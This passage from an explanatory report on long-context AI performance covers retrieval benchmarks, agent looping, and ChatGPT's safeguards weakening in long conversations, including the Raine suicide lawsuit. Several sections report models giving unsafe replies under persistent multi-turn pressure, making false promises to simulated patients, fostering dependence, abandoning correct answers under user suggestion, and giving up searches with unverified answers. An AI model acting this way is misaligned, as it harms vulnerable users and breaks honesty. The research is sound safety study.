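| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3% |

Qwen3.5-VL, an open model, came second, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading a chart was the easiest task for most of the models, and combining a chart with the text was the hardest for all of them. Auditors often need to combine the two, for example to notice that a chart on page 12 shows falling sales while the letter on page 3 promises growth. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o overall but still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

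### The Pokémon player that repeated itself

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming a game of *Pokémon Blue* played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. He wrote a harness, the software that passes information from the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. The model finished the game in 813 hours, while Zhang was still changing the harness. A second run, during which the harness did not change, took 406.5 hours.

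According to *Gemini 2.5*, the agent tended to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of the window. The Gemini Team calls this observation anecdotal, and it concerns one model in one game. They still use it to distinguish between using a long context for retrieval and using it for multi-step reasoning.

The length of the input can't be the whole explanation. Zhang had given the agent a pathfinding tool, a copy of the same model with its own instructions. The copy often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and planned routes of up to 50 moves, and once 150. But it had a single well-defined problem to solve, whereas the main agent's input consisted largely of its own past behavior. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so a history with forty failed attempts to leave a cave may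 make another failure more likely. Good recall would not help and might make things worse, so a needle test would not reveal the problem.

The images had little to do with the looping. Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness converted the game's memory into text, and the agent played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game. The same kind of loop could therefore appear in agents that work only with text. Pennec and colleagues saw one with their soap opera questions. They stopped their step-by-step planner after 15 steps because longer chains almost always repeated the same reasoning.

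AI Toolbox reports that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Zhang used, on November 2, 2026, and has redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. A company that restarts its agents at 100,000 tokens because of its experience with the old model will have to check whether that limit suits the replacement.

### Answers of a million tokens

For most of Gemini's history, its models could accept far more text than they could write. Gemini 3 Pro accepted a million tokens but could write no more than 64,000, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. Google announced its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 2026, in Koray Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on October 13. It can write up to 1,048,576 tokens in one response, according to Yang Liang's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026), published on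 the Chinese technology site DoNews. AI Toolbox lists a default limit of 65,536, so developers presumably have to request a higher one.

The input, the reasoning and the answer share one window, so no request can have both a full-length input and a full-length answer. An hour of video at the default setting takes 342,000 tokens and leaves about 707,000 for everything else. When the model writes the last chapter of a very long report, the first chapter is hundreds of thousands of tokens back. If Argon becomes less reliable as the context grows, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the last chapter may contradict the first.

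Qué!'s *Gemini 4 'Argon' ya responde con un millón de tokens* (2026), a Spanish news report, puts the model's longest possible answer at about 750,000 words. Google's ratio of tokens to words gives between 630,000 and 840,000. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read 750,000 words, compared with a little over three hours for the longest answer from Gemini 3 Pro. The output costs about $21 at Argon's December price, and paying a reviewer $40 an hour to read it would cost $2,000.

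At 500 words a page, the answer runs to 1,500 pages. Few people will read all of it, and spot checks are weaker than they may seem. A reviewer who reads 150 pages at random has a 10% chance of seeing the one page with a serious error. If there are five such pages, the chance of seeing at least one is 41%, and raising it to 95% would mean reading about 680 pages. Contradictions are even harder to catch, because the same reviewer has only about a 1% chance of reading both conflicting pages.

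A second model can read faster, but if its context window is the same size, the answer alone would fill it, leaving no room for the source documents or the model's own reasoning. Splitting the answer into parts would hide contradictions between the parts.

Software is easier to check because programmers can run it. Yang reports that Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code, and that it worked alone overnight to speed up an open-source project, cutting the time needed to prepare a session by 40%. Engineers can measure that speedup without reading every line. They can also run the project's existing tests to check whether the changes broke anything, although tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. There is no similar test for a 1,500-page report on a company's contracts, so its buyer would do better to ask for 20 pages, with a page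 reference for each finding, and spend the 50 hours on the contracts themselves.

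## The eight-needle retrieval test and what it misses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the same kind of test as their main measure of long-context ability, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of published scores. The model has to find one particular reply among eight replies to the same request. On inputs of about a million tokens, scores rose from 18.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later. But experiments on older models show that a model can copy the right passage word for word and still fail an easy question about it because the input is long.

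### How the test works

The test's name, MRCR, is short for multi-round coreference resolution. Google researchers introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version in April 2025, with two, four or eight needles. The two-needle form is the conversation test that GPT-4o usually failed, and model makers now mostly report version 2 with eight. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, describe how a question works:

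1. In a long artificial conversation, a user asks for many short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers, and repeats one request several times in identical words.
2. A final instruction asks for one of the replies to the repeated request by number, for example the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of letters in front of it.
3. The model must reproduce that reply exactly and add nothing else.
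4. A program checks for the random string and gives a score of zero if it is missing. Otherwise it measures how similar the model's text is to the correct reply.

The formula for similarity is

similarity = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the model's text + characters in the correct reply)

The program counts matching characters by finding the longest stretch the two texts share, then the longest shared stretches on either side of it, and so on.

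A small example has five requests: a riddle about cars, a riddle about boats, a poem about cars, and two more riddles about cars. The final instruction asks for the second riddle about cars, which is the fourth reply. A model that counts every riddle will return the second reply, and one that counts everything about cars will return the third. Suppose a model goes one car riddle too far and returns the fifth reply, "I sleep but never dream.", when the correct one is "I drink but never eat." The two replies have 24 and 22 characters and share 16, so the score is 2 × 16 / (24 + 22), or 70%. Full-length pieces usually have much less in common, so a wrong choice in the real test scores lower.

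A published score is the average similarity over many questions. A score of 96% could therefore mean that the model chose the wrong reply a few times in a hundred, or that it made small copying errors in many answers.

A model can find all eight requests by matching words, but only their order distinguishes them. If each exchange takes 500 tokens, a million-token conversation has about 2,000 exchanges, and the model has to keep count of the eight that matter. A model that found all eight and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so Sonnet 4.5's score of 18.5% was not much better than guessing among them.

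Mai and Attia tested leading models of 2025 on 100 MRCR questions with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Palmyra X5, a model by the company Writer, scored highest at 25.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4%, although it got 88% on questions whose answer was in one passage among many unrelated ones.

### Scores near a million tokens

The Claude scores below come from Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The GPT-5.4 scores come from OpenAI's announcement of that model in March, and the other two rows come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September.

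| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

*Long Context Benchmarks* warns against comparing scores from different sources. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting but reports Astra's best result at any setting. Anthropic itself reported a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 a month after the first announcement. The small gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means little. The OpenAI models are easier to compare with each other, and their score rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months.

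OpenAI also published GPT-5.4's scores on shorter inputs, which show where the decline began:

| Input length, in tokens | GPT-5.4's score |
| --- | --- |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 91.4% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 97.2% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to a million | 36.6% |

NoLiMa sets the threshold for effective length at 85% of a model's short-input score, which would be 82.7% for GPT-5.4 on this task. GPT-5.4 stays above that up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the longest input. Astra's 96.3% would meet the same standard even if it scored 100% on short inputs, because its threshold would then be 85%. Astra's effective context on this task is therefore about as long as its window.

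Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote when Astra came out that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. The scores support him on retrieval, but they don't measure how well the model reasons over long inputs. OpenAI has a separate test for that.

### Graph search at the same lengths

When it released MRCR, OpenAI pointed out that a reader could in theory solve an MRCR question in a single pass. A single pass does not work for Graphwalks, the graph search that GPT-4.1 mostly failed on long inputs. Suppose the input states that A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. The labels two steps from A are D and E. But the line about B and D may come half a million tokens before the line about A and B, when the reader has no reason to remember it.

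OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on this search with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% with inputs between 256,000 and a million. Graphwalks also has easier questions, in which the model must list every label that links directly to a given one. A reader who knew the question in advance could answer it in one pass. GPT-5.4's score on these questions still fell from 89.8% to 32.4%, so the need for several steps can't be the only cause of the decline.

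Length may not be the only reason scores fall on longer Graphwalks inputs. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) argues that a longer input contains a larger graph, so the problem itself gets harder. Graphwalks can still show progress from one model to the next, which has been substantial. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.4% on the multi-step search at a million tokens, more than three times GPT-5.4's score on its longest inputs. OpenAI's announcement of Astra has no Graphwalks score, so it doesn't show whether reasoning improved as much as retrieval.

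### Distractors, coherent text and long copies

Chroma makes a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that filling the context window is a bad idea. Its experiments are still useful because they hold the problem constant and vary only the length of the input. They covered 18 models from July 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models, all more than a year older than Astra.

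In one experiment, Chroma wrote eight needles for the same question and measured how close each was to the question in meaning. Models generally did well on short inputs even with the least similar needles, but as the input grew, their accuracy fell faster with those needles than with more similar ones. This extends NoLiMa's result to questions that require no outside knowledge. The needle's position made no notable difference.

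Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. One distractor contained similar advice from a professor, and another contained the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The first kind of failure would be better for someone reviewing a contract, because it signals that a person should check the text.

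All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the background text's sentences into random order than when it left the original essays and papers intact. Chroma has no firm explanation for this surprising result. Contracts and case files are coherent, whereas an MRCR conversation jumps from riddles to letters about erasers. If newer models also do worse with coherent text, MRCR may make retrieval look easier than it is in ordinary documents.

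Chroma also used a test closer to everyday chat, with 306 questions about a user's earlier conversations. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Letting models reason first improved their scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

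In the last experiment, models had to copy a text made up of one word, such as "apple", repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" among them. A one-line program can do this without error. Every model made more mistakes as the text grew, and some stopped copying altogether. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the attempts, once on the grounds that copying might reproduce copyrighted material, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of characters that were not in the input. The task has little practical use, but it requires an output that grows with the input, whereas MRCR answers stay short however long the conversation is.

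### Failing with the evidence in hand

The tomato question requires a model to find two dates and then subtract them, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the steps in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. They put the evidence first, where they expected it to be easy to find. They used three standard sets of problems, covering school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming tasks, and a fourth set in which the model had to add three numbers from a list of 50.

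In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted the recitation as correct only if it matched the original exactly. This doesn't prove that the model also retrieved everything while solving the problem, but it does show that it could. They ran the full experiment on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some of the results were:

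| Model and task | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with 30,000 added tokens | Exact recitation, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100% and 83% |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97% and 97% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99% and 89% |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100% and 99% |

Du and colleagues summarize the drops as 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points, though Llama's loss in school mathematics is slightly below that range. The 85-point drop is Llama's on the sums, where its recitation also got worse, so failed retrieval may explain part of it. Mistral's result on the same task is stronger evidence, because the model could recite nearly every problem perfectly but solved almost none. The added text nearly filled Mistral's 32,000-token window, but the model's accuracy had already fallen to 24% with 7,500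 added tokens, when it could still recite 98% of the problems.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums. The researchers then masked the added tokens, so that the model attended only to the evidence and the question, with a gap in the position numbers between them. Llama lost 50 points. Spreading attention over more tokens can't explain this loss, because the masked tokens received no attention.

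In another version, the blanks came first and the evidence was right next to the question. Llama lost 20 points on the sums and Mistral lost 17. The distance between evidence and question can't explain these losses, but the blanks could again have drawn attention away from the evidence. Each explanation fails in one of the two experiments, so both effects probably contribute. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models biased toward certain positions.

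Larger models held up much better. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7 points in school mathematics and 1 on the exam questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in school mathematics. Du and colleagues also report a 67.6-point drop for a Claude model on the exam questions, but they call the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text and Claude 3.5 in the table. Two of its four rows of results are also identical, which suggests a copying error, so the figure should be treated with caution. They did not test recitation on the larger models because some occasionally refused to recite, so the finding about perfect retrieval applies only to the two small models.

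### Reciting the evidence first

If length itself does the damage, a shorter input should help even when the model has already found what it needs. Du and colleagues turned this into a remedy with two requests:

1. Give the model the whole input and ask it to copy out the passages relevant to the question.
2. Start a new request that contains only those passages and the question, and ask for the answer.

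With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, the method raised Mistral's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no added text. GPT-4o improved less. On questions that required combining documents, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On questions that needed only one document, the method made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

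If the model fails to copy a clause in the first step, that clause is absent from the second request, and careful reasoning can't recover it. Better retrieval should therefore make recitation safer, and a model like Astra may be a better candidate for it than the models in the experiment. It is unclear whether Astra needs recitation, since nobody has published the same experiment on it.

The model also has to identify the relevant passages before it can copy them. In a graph search, it can't identify B's links as relevant until it has found B, so it would have to repeat the copying step several times. When a user asks for a summary of a whole case file, there is no short list of passages to copy.

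### Novels

A novel presents the same difficulty, because a good account of the plot draws on hundreds of scenes. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models whole novels and asked them to summarize the plot, describe the world of the story and say how much time passes in it. None of them had a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than many novels. The paper appeared in March 2026, six months before Astra.

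Scores on multiple-choice questions are much higher. In Mai and Attia's tests, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 97% of questions about the plots of novels, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Such a question usually concerns a single event, and having four options makes it easier still. The model may also know the book already. The test replaces the names of main characters to prevent this, but the sample question on the leaderboard's page is about dinosaurs and comes with a chapter called "The InGen Incident", which is enough to identify *Jurassic Park*.

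*Attention Flows* (2026) compares 5,550 summaries by people and models with the 150 novels they describe, matching each sentence of a summary to chapters of the book. The models' summaries differed systematically from the human ones in style and in how they drew on the novels. These differences don't necessarily make the models' summaries worse, but a retrieval test would not detect them. A lawyer who relies on a model's summary of a long file also relies on the model's choice of what to include.

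### Giving up in long searches

All these tests supply the long input at the start, but an agent that searches the web builds up its own input page by page, including its failed attempts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. They left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because those companies usually hide the models' reasoning, which they needed to read for the study.

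The models' main failure was stopping too early. As a search grew longer, but long before the context window was full, they increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they had marked as unverified in their reasoning. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's searches and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways. This also happened on questions that the same model got right in at least four of five attempts, so the questions were not simply too hard.

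Xia and colleagues also had a model label every step of GLM-4.7's searches as progress or struggle. Failure was generally more likely in searches with a larger share of struggle, when length was similar, and in longer searches, when the share of struggle was similar. Telling the agent to continue barely lowered GLM-4.7's failure rate on BrowseComp, from 58.2% to 57.8%. The failed attempts were still in its input, as they were for the Gemini agent that repeated its moves in *Pokémon*.

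Removing old material from the input helped more. When GLM-4.7 replaced its history with a summary every 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and it almost never gave up. But it used more than twice as many searches and page visits, so some of the gain came from searching longer. It also reached no answer within the limits in 41.6% of its attempts, as many searches that had previously stopped early now ran out of turns. Qwen3.5 did best when it delegated parts of the search to copies of itself that reported back only their results, which raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%.

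When the model stops searching early, it usually says so in its answer, which helps the user. The researchers ran each search several times, discarded the runs in which the model gave up or expressed doubt, and took a vote among the rest. On BrowseComp, this gave Qwen3.5 an accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a vote among all runs. The filter can't remove confident wrong answers, which were more common in short searches than in long ones.

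The newest closed models score far higher on BrowseComp. OpenAI reported 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.5% for Astra. These scores are not directly comparable with Qwen3.5's 35.0%, because Xia and colleagues used a sample of 100 questions and their own search software. Still, Astra can't be giving up on half the questions if it answers 91.5% of them correctly. BrowseComp is the closest thing in Astra's announcement to a test of reasoning over a long, messy input, although OpenAI does not report how long the inputs became or whether its software trimmed them.

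## ChatGPT's safeguards in very long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In 2026, researchers found declines in other models too, often within the first ten replies, so a chatbot can start to go wrong long before its context window is full.

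### The Raine lawsuit

The suit concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time of the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines filed it in San Francisco, claiming wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. To win on negligence, they must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

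OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. That count doesn't establish whether the safeguards held, because ChatGPT could still have given harmful answers at other times, and the total doesn't show whether the referrals to help came mostly at the beginning.

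The file of San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes a memorandum from lawyers for seven other plaintiffs, who wanted their suits and the Raines' handled together. The lawyers wrote that all eight suits accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. They blamed features including a memory that stockpiled intimate details, round-the-clock availability and heightened sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user).

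### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support. In the United States, ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. Safety classifiers block replies that violate the training, and ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions.

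OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked.

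OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for the safeguards to degrade, how often this happens or why. The word "degrade" describes the model's behavior but doesn't explain it, because the weights set in training don't change during a chat. The input does change, as the conversation's history takes up a larger share of it with every message.

### What "over 95%" means

Two months later, OpenAI reported progress with GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new set of long test conversations, based on real-world scenarios that OpenAI chose because they were likely to make the model fail. The company estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It also said that the October version of GPT-5 was safer in long conversations in which users ask for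 self-harm instructions, and that its safety held up better as those conversations continued.

The post gives neither the length of the conversations nor a definition of reliability, and the missing definition makes a large difference. If 95% is the share of conversations without a failure, one difficult conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it is the share of acceptable replies, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply among 50 is

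1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. Both readings also apply only to cases chosen for their difficulty, and OpenAI warns that its test error rates do not represent average traffic.

In OpenAI's automated grading of a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. The two sets contain different cases, so comparing their scores doesn't show that the model is safer in long conversations than in others. Clinicians who compared replies on such topics found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

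OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The plaintiffs' memorandum puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025, which would mean about a million such people a week. Even a low failure rate in ChatGPT's safeguards would affect many of them.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed warning signs that are hard to recognize from a single message. For example, someone might write one evening that they see no reason to go on, then open a new chat two days later to ask how to transfer a pet's registration to a friend. Without the earlier conversation, ChatGPT would have no reason to react to the question.

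OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries for such cases. They work roughly as follows:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about signs of possible suicide, self-harm or harm to others in a conversation.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalizes ChatGPT's answers.
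3. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT receives it.
4. ChatGPT takes the note into account and may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

The third step is the hardest because a summary is most useful when the new request looks ordinary. The system has to identify the summary as relevant before anything in the new conversation seems dangerous, and OpenAI does not explain how it does this. Mental health experts helped the company decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to use it.

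The same update included new training to help ChatGPT connect warning signs within one conversation. OpenAI tested both situations with simulated high-risk cases and reported how much more often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

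OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the update, or say whether the gains are relative increases or percentage points. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, a relative gain of 50% is possible only if the starting rate was at most two-thirds, and a gain of 50 points only if it was at most half. Before the update, ChatGPT therefore failed in at least a third of the long self-harm scenarios, although OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability seven months earlier. The two tests use different conversations, and the gap between their results shows how much such a percentage depends on the cases the company selects.

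OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times. They scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because ChatGPT can't check a summary against the original conversation. If a summary attributes a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user, later replies may treat the wrong person as in danger. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

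### The lawsuit in December 2026

On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the coordination of 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

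By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims but not necessarily the negligence claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, also from December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

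One of the newest suits concerns a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI's October update and a few weeks before it announced safety summaries. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The court has not ruled on the allegations, but the case will require OpenAI to defend a later version of ChatGPT than the one Adam Raine used.

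### Lost messages and other possible causes

OpenAI's hotline example has at least four possible explanations. Truncation may have removed the user's disclosure from the input. The model may have followed the direction of the conversation, so that each concession made the next more likely. It may have yielded because the user kept disagreeing with it. Or the danger may have been clear only from many messages taken together, none of which was alarming alone.

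The right remedy depends on the cause. If truncation removed the disclosure, a note about it would help, but the note would do less for a model that still has the disclosure in its input and goes along with the user anyway. Cutting old messages might help a model that is copying its own earlier concessions, but make the loss from truncation worse.

Truncation is plausible in a conversation that lasts for months, because ChatGPT's window on most plans is far smaller than the model's full window. But no public evidence shows that it played a part in the Raine case, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention it. Truncation also can't explain the failures that several experiments from 2026 found in conversations of only a few messages, which fit easily into the window.

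### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a user persists after a refusal. They tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

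For short conversations, the researchers had both sides write two alternatives at every turn, which produced 2,048 versions of the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of versions doubles with every turn, so for longer conversations they instead ran 2,500 single exchanges for each combination, up to the model's 51st reply. The share of safe replies fell in all of them:

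| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 44 points on the medical request by its sixth reply and only 18 more over the next 45 replies. A company would detect most of this decline by testing its model with six exchanges, but nearly none of it by testing with single questions.

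The experiment also provides some evidence that the direction of a conversation influences a model's replies. Llama Guard labeled the simulated user's messages too, and these generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer too. Earlier requests and concessions were still in the input, and they may have led the model to continue the pattern, much as a history of failed moves seems to have done with the Gemini agent that played *Pokémon*.

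Salmani and Lewis say that their results don't show that length alone causes the decline. A message such as "please continue" looks safe to a classifier even when it asks for more of something harmful. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures combine models that had just started giving unsafe replies with models that had been giving them since much earlier. Salmani and Lewis did not send the same final message with and without the earlier exchange, which would isolate the effect of the history. They also tested only two requests, so the results can't show how common the problem is across other topics.

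### Simulated patients

A chatbot comforting someone in distress can promise too much, even though most people in distress do not set out to break its rules. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure using 50 fictional patients, each with a background, a psychological vulnerability and a plan for gradually raising the pressure. GPT-5.2 played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, and also judged the replies.

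A conversation ended as soon as the model crossed one of the boundaries set for that patient. The model could cross a boundary by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, acting as a therapist, presenting itself as the patient's main support, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm or giving direct medical advice.

The researchers compared two kinds of pressure. In one, the patient followed the prepared plan whatever the model replied. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness.

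| Result | Prepared plan | Adaptive pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with a crossed boundary | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first one | 9.21 | 4.64 |

The models failed equally often whether the patient followed a prepared plan or adapted. They failed about twice as fast when the patient adapted, so the number of turns can't be the only cause. In the prepared plans, the pressure also rises as the conversation gets longer. One patient's plan begins with six rounds of small talk about her work at a café, so a failure in the ninth round may only reflect when the difficult questions began. A fairer test of length would ask the same difficult question after three rounds of small talk and after thirty.

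About half of the failures were promises of certainty, such as telling a patient with panic attacks that nothing would happen to them. Another 20.5% involved taking on a professional's role, and 12.1% encouraged dependence on the chatbot. Few replies condoned self-harm. The overall failure rate of 87% is therefore much less alarming than if the failures had been like the one in OpenAI's hotline example, although Cheng and colleagues argue that false reassurance can keep an anxious person from seeking care.

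### Correct answers that don't last

Agreement with the user is easier to measure when a question has a known answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions turned into short conversations. A model first chose between the correct answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, a simulated user suggested the remaining wrong answers one at a time, without arguing or giving reasons, and asked after each suggestion whether the model wanted to stick to its answer or switch.

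In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, so that the model should choose "none of the above" and stay with it. In a third, they offered either the correct answer or another wrong one to models that had just chosen "none of the above". These are the results for two OpenAI models on difficult real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
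| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when all options appear at once | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Correct at first and after every wrong suggestion | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| "None of the above" at first and after every wrong suggestion | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| Switched from "none of the above" to a wrong answer | 53.0% | 20.1% |
| Switched from "none of the above" to the correct answer | 94.4% | 92.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost always kept its correct answers, but by the end it had abandoned "none of the above" in about half the cases. This could matter when a worried person suggests one illness after another, because the right reply may be that none of them fits. The paper also reports each model's drop from its single-question score on this task, but the single-question scores listed are identical to those for ordinary accuracy, so the size of the drop is doubtful.

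Guo and colleagues use the term "conversation tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it receives the options one at a time. The loss appeared within a handful of short messages, so neither truncation nor a crowded context window can explain it.

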